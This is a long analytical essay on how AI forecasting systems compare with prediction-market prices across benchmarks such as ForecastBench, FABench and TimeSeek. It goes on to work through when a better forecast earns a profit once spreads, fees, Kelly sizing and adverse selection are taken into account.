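ForecastBench avoids leaked outcomes by asking only about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, poses 500 questions every two weeks. Half of them, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program uses data series to write the other half, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The two halves count equally. New systems join the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier scores are unreliable.

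Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions that settle first tend to have short deadlines. A good score on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress several years ahead. Few of the questions are about AI, either. In an early version, 259 of 6,402 were on science and technology, while more than half were on security and defense.

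Systems join at different times and answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For the other questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from the results of the systems that answered them.

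Suppose the average difficulty is 0.08. System A scores 0.15 on hard questions where the market scored 0.16, and System B scores 0.07 on easy ones where the market scored 0.05. System A's adjusted score is 0.07 and System B's is 0.10. System A now ranks higher, as it should, since it beat the market and System B did not.

The adjustment works perfectly only if a system's advantage over the market is the same on hard and easy questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises, the average system's error rises by only about two-thirds as much, so most systems look better against the market on hard questions.

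The adjustment matters even more for comparisons with people. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered ForecastBench's questions for the only time. Good Judgment objects that newer systems have never been tested on the same questions as the superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and in July 2026 it announced a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

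### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench began reporting scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A Brier score can be converted to a scale where higher is better, using the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In the live test of 64 markets, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score of 0.1002 converts to 68.3, and the market's 0.1111 converts to 66.7.

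The index measures how close forecasts are to outcomes, not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51. The index can also reward exaggeration. On a single question, it depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would do best on average by answering 100%. This incentive almost disappears over hundreds of independent questions.

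On ForecastBench, a forecaster's index can change even when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because harder questions raised the average difficulty that the formula adds to every score, so index values from different months aren't directly comparable.

Using the index, Dominus calculated that a system that repeated every price in its prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions as of August 11, 2026. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they did slightly worse than if they had simply copied it, though a reader who saw only the 68.1 might think they were good forecasters.

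### When markets and AI forecasters influence each other

These comparisons treat the market and the AI forecaster as separate, but they increasingly influence each other. In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's live odds on World Cup matches, labeled with Kalshi as the source, according to *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). If OpenAI did the same for AI contracts, someone who asked ChatGPT about the next model release might get the market's forecast instead of an independent one.

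AI forecasts can also affect market prices, because AI systems now trade on prediction markets and human traders can ask a chatbot before they bet. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. A market price may therefore already reflect the forecasts of the models that researchers compare with it.

Suppose an AI forecaster working alone would give an event a 60% chance, while human traders working alone would price it at 40 cents. Now suppose that the AI forecaster gives equal weight to its own estimate and the market price, and that half of the money in the market follows its published forecast. If the price is the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs, then

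forecast = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × price, and price = 0.5 × forecast + 0.5 × 40.

The forecast ends at about 53% and the price at about 47 cents. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to less than 7, although neither the forecaster nor the traders have learned anything new about the event, and their agreement would look like confirmation even if both were wrong.

Blocking market sites during a test removes only the market's influence on the AI forecaster. Researchers could also check whether market prices or the AI's forecasts move first, as Crosier did with weather forecasts. If prices keep moving towards the AI's earlier forecasts, those forecasts may have contained information that prices didn't yet reflect. But the forecasts would have to stay private until the questions settled, or prices might move towards them because traders were following them.

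## Do AI forecasters now match or beat market prices?

AI forecasters did not match market prices in 2024. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which reviews that early work, reports that single language models fell well short of human experts on real questions. One system with news search came close to the accuracy of human crowds, and the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Alur and colleagues report that on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the best listed language model had a Brier score of 0.133 (lower is better), compared with 0.145 for the median forecasts of the general public and 0.111 for those of superforecasters. On the questions that came from markets and forecasting sites, the best language model scored 0.109 even though it was given the current price, and repeating that price would have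 scored 0.096. OpenAI's o3, announced that December, lowered the best overall language-model score to 0.122.

### Forecasting from memory

Later models still do badly if they can't look anything up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without search or background information. On the half that settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Answering about 32% every time, roughly the share that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.216.

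Even that small lead may come partly from memorized outcomes. The study treats those questions as new to all four Claude models, but it lists a training cutoff of January 2026 for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009. The study includes no market prices, so it can't show how far the models were behind traders.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares AI forecasts with market prices on 208 questions from Manifold, the play-money market. The average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than answering 50% every time, while the final market price scored 0.098. Traders had access to later news than the models, so a fairer comparison uses the market price on the day each model's training data ended. Each model's Brier score was still between 1.61 and 2.64 times the market's.

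A model without search misses news that moves prices. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the price of a contract on its release before the end of 2025 jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. OpenAI's o3, whose knowledge ended in May 2024, could not have known about the announcement without searching. In the live test of 64 markets that Alur and colleagues ran in August 2025, their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it.

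### Forecasting with search

Search closes most of the gap between AI forecasters and market prices. Alur and colleagues' largest comparison covers 322 markets on politics, economics, finance, AI and technology that settled between April 2 and May 23, 2025. They asked about each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. Their system, the AIA Forecaster, had an average squared error of 0.126, 14% higher than the market price's 0.111. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.132. On the easier ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

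The less accurate forecast still improved the more accurate one. Let *A* be the system's Brier score, *M* the market's, and *C* the average product of their errors on the same question, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. A mixture that gives the system a weight of *w* then scores

*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*M* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*.

Adding a little of the system's forecast lowers this score whenever *C* is smaller than *M*. If the system only repeated the price, *C* would equal *M* and mixing would not improve the score. The best weights were about one-third for the system and two-thirds for the market, so a price of 60 cents and a system forecast of 75% would combine to about 65%. The mixture scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone. These figures imply that *C* was about 0.097, compared with 0.111 for *M*.

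The 95% interval for the system's weight was 12% to 47%, so the gain probably wasn't luck. But the five forecasts for each market share an outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to 322 than to 1,610.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on FABench in October 2026. All 287 questions date from July 1, 2026, and 54 of them match a Polymarket contract. On those 54, three of the eight models with search scored above the market on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Six of the eight scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points.

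The best model's lead of 2.7 points over 54 questions is weak evidence that it beats the market. If the market scored 60 on the index, which is a Brier score of 0.16, a model at 62.7 would have a Brier score of 0.139, or 0.021 lower. If the differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error over 54 questions is about 0.014. The lead would then be about one and a half standard errors, and the best of eight models will often have a lead that large by chance.

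The market prices were also a weaker benchmark than the name Polymarket suggests. Of the 54 questions, 33 came from Polymarket, and the contracts behind them had a median lifetime volume of $10,400 and a minimum of $732. Some of that trading must have happened after Wang and colleagues recorded the prices on July 1. AI wrote the other 21 questions, which were then matched to contracts. Of those contracts, 19 used a different source for the result or a different rule on postponement than the question did.

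The choice of questions may have favored the models too, through the same flaw that Paleka and colleagues found in other backtests. Every Polymarket question had to settle by September 16, 2026, yet one of the paper's examples is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?", which could settle that early only as a Yes. A handful of such questions would matter in a set of 54, because they reward any forecaster who leans towards Yes. (GPT-6 Astra might also have had a clue to this answer in its own name.)

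FABench is therefore good evidence that models with search now come close to the prices of thinly traded contracts, but it does not show convincingly that they beat them. The amount a model read affected its results more than its prior knowledge did. Across all 287 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 index points from searching. Kimi K3 opened about seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points. GPT-6 Astra finished first with 58.4 points, which means its squared error was only about 31% lower than that of answering 50% every time.

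### Early and late in a market's life

A market price improves as traders learn more, so an AI forecaster may be more accurate than the price in a market's first week but less accurate in its last. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested this on 150 Kalshi markets that settled after October 2025. Ten models forecast each market at five points between its opening and its close, with and without search but always without access to the price.

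The table gives the Brier scores of four of the models with search, as percentages of the market's score at the same point. A percentage below 100% means the model was more accurate than the market.

| Model | Just after opening | A quarter through | Halfway | Three-quarters through | Just before close | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 94% | 114% | 117% | 183% | 107% |
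| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 110% | 134% | 160% | 196% | 125% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108% | 125% | 137% | 151% | 173% | 131% |
| Qwen3-235B | 113% | 140% | 196% | 202% | 233% | 162% |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none did just before it closed or over all five time points combined.

The collapse at the end looks worse than it is, because the market is by then nearly certain and usually right, so a small absolute difference becomes a large ratio. For example, a model that scores 0.037 when the market scores 0.020 has 185% of the market's score, although the gap is only 0.017. Traders may also have had newer information, since the search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, while the market price came from that date. Missing a day of news matters little three months ahead of the outcome, but on the last day that news can settle the question.

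Models also did best against the market when traders were unsure. For prices between 40 and 60 cents, seven of the ten models beat the market, and Claude Opus 4.5's squared error was 30% below the market's. Prices in that range have an average squared error, or Brier score, of about 0.25, so Claude's must have been about 0.17. For prices below 10 cents or above 90, every model did worse than the market, and Claude's squared error was 69% higher than the market's.

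The market price affects how seriously to take an AI forecast that contradicts it. Claude differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 cases. Claude's side won 81% of the time when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but only 20% of the time when the price was within 10 cents of either extreme. The 81% figure comes from 68 forecasts, some of them about the same market on different dates. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these subgroups.

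Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that models were also slower than traders to take in new information as an event approached. Their live benchmark, Prophet Arena, adds 20 events a day from prediction markets. The paper covers 72,136 contracts on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Every model receives the same news, gathered by a single search system, and the latest prices and trading volumes.

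Many of the models on Prophet Arena were well calibrated, and some showed promising returns in simulated bets. But the models could see the market prices, so some of their calibration may have come from traders. The average event also had 53 contracts, many of them on unlikely outcomes, whose probabilities are easy to estimate roughly.

An AI forecaster that sees market prices can sometimes tell that one must be wrong because two of them are inconsistent. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a contract on more than three inches of rain in Dallas cost more than one on more than two inches. Partly because public weather data contradicted the traders, the model gave a 3% chance to an outcome they treated as nearly certain, and the outcome did not happen. Kalshi's contracts on an AGI announcement had the same kind of inconsistency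 in June 2026.

### What goes wrong

On 76 of FABench's 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a 50% forecast, whether or not they could search. On another 41, they did worse than 50% without search but better with it, and on 11 the reverse was true. The Bank of Korea's July decision was typical of the questions where search helped. Without search, the models relied on a long run of unchanged interest rates and gave a 60 to 83% chance that the bank would leave them unchanged again. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split, that inflation was speeding up and that the governor had hinted at a change. None then gave more than a 30% chance of no change, and the bank raised rates.

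Wang and colleagues traced the failures to three kinds of error. One is trusting a specific rumor over a newer official statement. Asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its crew capsule by September 15, no model gave a probability above 40% with only a news archive to search. With web search, four models rose to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, although the head of the program had since said it would launch at the end of 2026 or later. There was no launch. The same mistake is easy to make on questions about AI releases, because rumored dates are common and labs often say little.

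Models also follow a public consensus when it is wrong. They gave a 72 to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, because nearly every published forecast was above that figure. Some models found lower forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. The film earned $43.1 million. Traders can make the same mistake, so comparing a model's forecast with the market price won't necessarily reveal it.

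The last error is applying a correct fact to the wrong case. The models were asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. They found a months-long production schedule for a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. After a full search, none gave a probability above 35%, but the Mint had already rushed out a $1 coin or was about to. A forecaster could make the same mistake by using the release history of Google's Pro models to predict when a Flash model will be released.

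Calibration varies more between models than accuracy does. FABench measures calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their accuracy differed by less than one index point. Astra is therefore the better choice for someone who needs to compare a probability with a cost, such as an insurer or a trader. Searching improved calibration for seven of the eight models.

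Studies differ on whether AI forecasters are overconfident or underconfident. KalshiBench, a 2025 test on 300 Kalshi questions, found that leading models were overconfident and that most scored worse than a constant forecast, according to Li and colleagues. Before its final correction, the AIA Forecaster was underconfident, with forecasts too close to 50%. Averaging may explain part of the difference. The AIA Forecaster averages ten runs, and a run at 95% and another at 45% would average to 70%. A correction that suits an average of ten runs could therefore make a single model's forecasts worse.

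### Why the results differ

Dividing each AI Brier score by the market's score on the same questions puts all the studies on the same scale as the TimeSeek table, where a figure below 100% means the AI was more accurate. The FABench figures are approximate and assume that the market scored 60 on the Brier Index. A market score of 55 or 65 would change the figures for models with search by only two or three percentage points.

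| Test | Compared with | AI score as a share of the market's |
|---|---|---|
| *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, each model | 208 Manifold questions | 161–264% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight models without search | 54 Polymarket-linked questions | about 109–161% |
| Lee and colleagues, ten models with search, all five dates | 150 Kalshi markets | 107–162% |
| Alur and colleagues, settled markets | 322 markets | 114% |
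| Alur and colleagues, live markets | 64 markets | 90% |
| Wang and colleagues, best six models with search | 54 Polymarket-linked questions | about 87–109% |
| Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 just after opening | 150 Kalshi markets | 83% |

Search accounts for much of the spread in results. In TimeSeek, Claude Opus 4.5's squared error over all five dates was 59% above the market's without search and 7% above it with search. Timing matters about as much. With search, the same model's error rose from 83% of the market's at the opening to 183% at the close. AI forecasters will therefore compare better with the market in a study that collects forecasts soon after markets open than in one that collects them later, even if both use the same model.

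Most of these results also concern small markets, where a price may rest on a few old offers. Alur and colleagues required at least 5,000 contracts traded, which may represent only a few thousand dollars. The median market in TimeSeek had drawn $35,000, and the median for FABench's Polymarket questions was $10,400. By comparison, Polymarket's contract on the best AI model at the end of June 2026 had drawn $15 million two weeks before its deadline. An AI forecaster that beats the price in a small market is useful to a reader who wants a probability, but it might do worse against a price that professional firms correct every day.

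The most obvious explanation for FABench's good results is that it tested newer models, in systems from the summer and autumn of 2026, while the AIA Forecaster dates from 2025. But FABench's contracts were also less heavily traded, and its question set was small and possibly slanted. Running the 2025 system on FABench's 54 questions would separate these causes. Running the 2026 models on the 322 markets from 2025 wouldn't, because the models may have learned the outcomes in training.

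### Professionals are a different yardstick

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that Metaculus compares AI systems with people and with one another on a common scale. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI. AFP reported in October, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that no AI had won the cup before.

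Winning a cup is less impressive than it sounds, because the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good, and a machine can answer every question and revise its forecasts daily. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, gives a more informative comparison, between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The result in spring 2026 was similarly close, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

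Metaculus usually calculates a lead in such comparisons as 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. If Wilson's points work the same way, a lead of 20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 means about 0.26% more probability.

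Better models alone may not explain such a fast change. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month, or 11 a year. If the two scales are comparable, the rest of the change would have to come from better search, better ways of combining forecasts, or differences between the seasons' questions.

An AI forecaster that ties with professionals may still do better or worse than the market. Metaculus chooses its professionals for their records and can weight their forecasts equally, while traders with more money have more influence on a market price, which also tends to overvalue longshots. But traders can react within minutes, and some may have inside information that outsiders couldn't find. Professionals can also answer questions that have no market, and when a market exists, they can usually see its price before they answer.

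Whether expert forecasters or market prices are harder to beat depends on the question. According to Alur and colleagues, superforecasters scored 0.074 on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets and forecasting sites, while the price or crowd forecast scored 0.097 (lower is better). Good Judgment says its forecasters also beat Polymarket on central-bank decisions. In both cases, an AI that tied with the experts would have beaten the market. But the market could easily be harder to beat on a busy contract where insiders trade.

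The same caution applies to ForecastBench's current standings. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that AI models have likely matched superforecasters on the benchmark, but half of its questions have no market price. On the other half, the superforecasters' index was 75.6 in August 2026, well above the 70.9 that Dominus calculated for copying every market price. An AI could therefore beat the market price on those questions and still be behind the superforecasters.

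### Forecasts about AI

None of these studies compares AI forecasters with markets on AI questions alone. The closest comparison is TimeSeek's set of 30 Kalshi markets on science and technology, where all ten models were less accurate than the market price. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a squared error 15% above the market's, while the other nine were 19% to 72% above it. Searching made six of the ten models less accurate in this category.

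In FABench, by contrast, a full search helped most on technology questions, raising scores by an average of 6.3 index points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the deciding evidence on a product release is often on the company's own site, which a news archive may not include. For example, web search clearly helped on the question of whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July. But only four of the 27 technology questions came directly from Polymarket, far too few for a comparison with traders.

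Traders and a panel of eight disagree about an open Kalshi market on AI coding models. Each contract pays if its company "has the top-ranked model" on LiveBench, "ranked by 'Coding Average' on Dec 31, 2026", according to Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. On August 27, 2026, traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, 商傳媒 reported. The panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0%, slightly behind OpenAI at 36.7%. It also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi didn't list would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

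商傳媒 calls the group an "AI panel" and describes its members as eight experts but names none of them, so it is unclear whether they were people or language models. The 25-point gap between the panel and the market may therefore not be a disagreement between AI and humans.

The traders and the panel seem to have weighed the same facts differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the LiveBench ranking with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Traders favored the leader. Seven of the eight panelists said an upset would most likely come from a new OpenAI model under its Codex coding brand, which the GPT-5.6 family still lacked. If the lead changed about once in seven months, as it has on Arena, the leader would have a 54% chance, or (6/7)⁴, of still being first after four months. This is closer to the traders' figure than to the panel's, although LiveBench is a different ranking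 and the Arena rate is based on only two changes.

Another forecast also gave Anthropic a lower chance than the market did, but differed from the panel's forecast on Anthropic's rivals. An undated page from Octagon, apparently from early 2026, compares its model's forecasts with market prices on which company will have the best coding model at the end of the year. The model gave Anthropic 37.2%, against the market's 49.0%, and Google 25.0%, against the market's 11.0%. It also gave OpenAI a lower chance than the market did. Octagon saw no compelling evidence that the market was wrong.

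OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and later models since August, so the 60-cent price and the panel's 35% forecast are out of date. Both can still be scored when the contract settles. If Anthropic finishes first, the squared error will be 0.16 for the price and 0.42 for the panel. If it doesn't, the errors will be 0.36 and 0.12. The panel's forecast had the lower expected error if Anthropic's true chance in August was below 47.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. But we can't tell that chance from one result. If it was 50%, the price was closer to the true chance, but the panel would still score better half the time.

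## When does a better forecast earn money?

Forecasting more accurately than the market is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trader to make a profit. Her result depends on which contracts she disagrees with the market price on, how much she bets on each, and what the trades cost.

### From accuracy to profit

Let *f* be her forecast, *m* the market price and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she buys *f* − *m* contracts, so that she bets more where she disagrees more, and a negative number means she buys No. Each contract earns *y* − *m*, so her profit is (*f* − *m*)(*y* − *m*). Multiplying out the brackets shows that this equals

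½ [(*m* − *y*)² − (*f* − *y*)² + (*f* − *m*)²].

The first square is the market's squared error and the second is hers. Averaged over many contracts, they become Brier scores (lower is better), so

average profit = ½ (market's Brier score − her Brier score + average squared disagreement).

The last term can't be negative, so before costs, a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market always makes money with this betting rule, and one with a slightly worse score may also make money. Suppose the market scores 0.180, the forecaster scores 0.185, and their average squared disagreement is 0.020. Her average profit is ½ × (−0.005 + 0.020), or 0.0075. If she buys one contract for each percentage point of disagreement, that is 75 cents per market. A typical disagreement is about 14 points (the square root of 0.020), so she earns roughly 5 cents per contract.

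She profits because her forecasts tend to differ from the price in the right direction. For every 10 points by which she disagrees with the price, events turn out on average 3.75 points more favorable to her side than the price implied (0.0075 / 0.020 = 37.5%). She makes money before costs if this fraction, *b*, is above zero, but she is more accurate than the market only if it is above one-half. Between zero and one-half, she moves away from the price in the right direction, but so far that her forecasts are less accurate than the price.

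The same fraction is the best weight to give her forecast when mixing it with the price. For the AIA Forecaster, that weight was about one-third on the 322 markets from 2025, and the average squared difference between its forecast and the price was about 0.043. Betting in proportion to the difference on each market would have earned about ½ × (0.111 − 0.126 + 0.043), or 0.014 per market, before costs.

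A forecaster with a better Brier score than the market can still lose money if she bets the same amount on every contract, because the Brier score gives large disagreements more weight. Suppose ten contracts cost 50 cents each. On nine of them she forecasts 52% and the true chance is 45%, and on the tenth she forecasts 80% and the true chance is 75%. Her expected Brier score is better than the market's. But if she buys ten of each contract, she loses an average of 50 cents on each of the nine and gains an average of $2.50 on the tenth, for an expected loss of $2. If she instead buys one contract per percentage point of disagreement with the price, she has 2 of each of the nine and 30 of the tenth, and her expected gain is $6.60.

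*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* proves a general version of this result. Every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does, has its own matching betting rule. In a market where trading is free, a forecaster who follows that betting rule makes an expected profit whenever their expected score is better than the market's. The paper also proves that no essentially different betting rule can guarantee this.

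### Spreads and fees

Now suppose she forecasts 60% for a contract with a bid of 53 cents and an ask of 55, so the midpoint is 54. On Kalshi, a trader who accepts a standing offer usually pays a fee of

0.07 × price × (1 − price)

per contract. Kalshi gave this formula in a 2022 regulatory filing, and Allium's *Kalshi Fees* shows it still in use in September 2026, although Kalshi's *Fees* warns that some markets have different rates. At 55 cents the fee is 1.73 cents. Her edge, the expected profit after costs, is 60 − 55 − 1.73, or about 3.3 cents.

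That calculation assumes her forecast is the best estimate of the probability. If *b* is one-half, the best estimate is 57%, halfway between her forecast and the midpoint, and her expected profit is only 0.3 cents per contract. If *b* is one-third, as it was for the AIA Forecaster, the best estimate is 56% and she should expect to lose 0.7 cents per contract.

Polymarket uses the same formula, but its rate depends on the subject. In late November 2026, the rate was 0.05 for technology and elections, 0.01 for other politics, and zero for geopolitics.

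| Fee rate | Fee at 55¢ | Edge if 60% is right | Edge if 57% is right | Edge if 56% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, general (0.07) | 1.73¢ | 3.27¢ | 0.27¢ | −0.73¢ |
| Polymarket, technology (0.05) | 1.24¢ | 3.76¢ | 0.76¢ | −0.24¢ |
| Polymarket, politics other than elections (0.01) | 0.25¢ | 4.75¢ | 1.75¢ | 0.75¢ |

If Polymarket classes a contract on the best AI model as technology and one on an AI law as politics, a forecaster who is equally skilled at both could lose money on the first and make money on the second.

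Very small orders cost more per contract. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange rounds most customers' balances down to the cent after a trade. Someone who buys a single contract at 55 cents therefore pays 57 cents in total, which eliminates the 0.27-cent edge. On an order of 100 contracts, rounding adds less than a cent to the total.

A trader who sells before settlement pays a second fee. Suppose the price moves to match her forecast the next day, with a bid of 59 cents and an ask of 61. If she sells at 59, she pays a fee of 1.69 cents and keeps a profit of only 0.6 cents per contract. Kalshi charges no settlement fee, so if 60% is the right probability, holding the contract to settlement earns her 3.3 cents on average.

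The costs of buying Yes or No create a range of estimates in which she shouldn't trade. In this example, she should buy Yes only if her best estimate is above 56.7%, and No only if it is below 51.3%. With *b* at one-third, her own forecast would have to be above 62% or below 46% to justify a bet.

### The Kelly rule

Even with a real edge, she can go broke by betting too much. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, chooses the share of her money that makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run. If *p* is the probability, *c* the cost of a contract including the fee, and *k* the share she stakes, she maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth,

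*p* log(1 + *k*(1 − *c*)/*c*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *k*),

and the answer is

*k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's traders make this bet because they have logarithmic utility. If she has $1,000, her forecast is 60% and a contract costs her 56.73 cents, she should stake 7.6% of her money, or $76. If the right probability is 57%, she should stake only 0.6%, or $6, so a three-point error in her forecast makes her bet about twelve times too large.

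The next table shows how her wealth would typically change after 100 independent bets like this one.

| Share of wealth staked each time | If 60% is right | If 57% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (Kelly for 60%) | +24% | −17% |
| 1.9% (a quarter of that) | +10% | −0.5% |
| 0.6% (Kelly for 57%) | +3% | +0.1% |

If the true probability is 57%, every one of these bets has a positive expected profit, yet the trader who stakes 7.6% typically loses a sixth of her money. Each loss leaves her with less to bet, which reduces her later gains, and when bets are large this effect outweighs a small edge. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount. They give up some growth if the forecast is right but avoid most of the damage if it is wrong.

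The rule can do worse when an event has several possible outcomes. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* gives a three-way example, which might be a contract on which of three companies will have the best AI model:

| Company | Price | Forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80¢ | 64% | 10% |
| B | 10¢ | 32% | 10% |
| C | 10¢ | 4% | 80% |

Both the traders and the forecaster are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer to the truth. The Kelly rule for several outcomes divides $100 between the companies in proportion to their forecast probabilities. That buys 80 contracts on A, 320 on B and 40 on C, which together pay back $72 on average, a loss of $28. Betting one contract per percentage point of difference between the forecast and the price means buying 22 contracts on B and selling 16 on A and 6 on C, for an expected gain of $7. The Kelly rule sizes bets as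 if the forecast were true, but proportional bets make money on average whenever the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is.

### How much the market will sell

These calculations assume that she can buy as many contracts as she likes at 55 cents. With $10,000 and a 60% forecast, she would buy about 1,330 under the Kelly rule. Suppose the order book has only 100 for sale at 55 cents, 200 at 57 and 500 at 59. With the fee, each of the last 500 costs more than 60 cents, so she stops at 300 contracts and expects to make $5.84. If the right probability is 57%, only the first 100 are worth buying, and her expected profit is 27 cents. Many AI markets have so few contracts on offer that even an excellent forecaster could earn very little from them.

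In busy markets, traders can place much larger orders without moving the price much. In July 2026, River Markets' *kalshi fees* found that the size of a 50,000-contract order on Kalshi would raise its average price by only 0.11 cents. The fee was the larger cost, at $598, or 1.2 cents per contract.

Moving the price also takes away the advantage that let a less accurate forecaster profit. Suppose a trader keeps buying until the price reaches her own forecast, and the price rises steadily as she buys. She pays (*f* + *m*)/2 per contract on average, and her profit becomes

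(*f* − *m*)(*y* − (*f* + *m*)/2) = ½ [(*m* − *y*)² − (*f* − *y*)²].

The squared disagreement drops out, so she makes money only if she is more accurate than the market. The forecaster who scored 0.185 against the market's 0.180 would lose 0.0025 per market instead of earning 0.0075. Some prediction markets work this way by design, using a formula to set the price after each trade. Polymarket did so before it adopted an order book. On an order book, a forecaster with *b* between zero and one-half can profit from small bets but not from bets large enough to move the price all the way to her forecast.

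### Who is selling?

She could avoid the taker's fee by placing her own order and waiting for someone to accept it. Polymarket charges nothing for such orders, and Kalshi charges for them only in some markets. In River Markets' example, waiting cut the fee from $598 to $155. If she bids 54 cents on Polymarket and the right probability is 57%, her edge seems to rise from 0.76 cents to 3 cents.

However, she doesn't choose when the order fills. Suppose there is a 20% chance that bad news cuts the probability to 37% before she can cancel, and that otherwise it is 62%, which averages 57%. After bad news, someone who has seen it always sells to her. Otherwise, a seller turns up 40% of the time. Of 100 such orders, 20 fill after bad news and 32 fill without it, so the contracts she gets are worth

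(20 × 37 + 32 × 62) / 52 = 52.4 cents

on average. She paid 54. The contracts that would have made her money are mostly the ones she failed to buy. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is the same risk that leads professional traders to widen their spreads when insiders are about. whirligigbear, in *Maker/Taker Math on Kalshi*, describes the choice between accepting an offer and making one as a choice between fees and adverse selection.

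Accepting an offer doesn't fully remove the problem, since the seller may still know something she doesn't. An AI forecaster that finds a 30-point gap on a contract about next week's model release may have spotted a pricing mistake, or it may have missed this morning's announcement. *b* measures how often such gaps have turned out to be pricing mistakes in the past. It can differ between small and large gaps, so an average over all of them may be too high for the large ones.

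Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes research that separates traders' skill at picking the right side from their skill at getting a good price. The two skills were nearly unrelated, and getting a good price determined who made money. Automated traders on the largest prediction market picked the right side only 49.9% of the time. Ordinary customers seem to do badly against professionals. In November 2026, New York City Council investigators reported "highly disproportionate net losses" among individual accounts compared with institutional ones (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). The findings are preliminary and cover prediction markets in general.

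### Money that can't be used twice

A bet also ties up money until the contract settles or she sells it. Interest on open positions, where a venue pays it, makes up for what the money would have earned in a bank, but not for the other bets she could have made. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, rank possible trades by expected return per month,

(*f*/*m* − 1) × 30 / (days to settlement),

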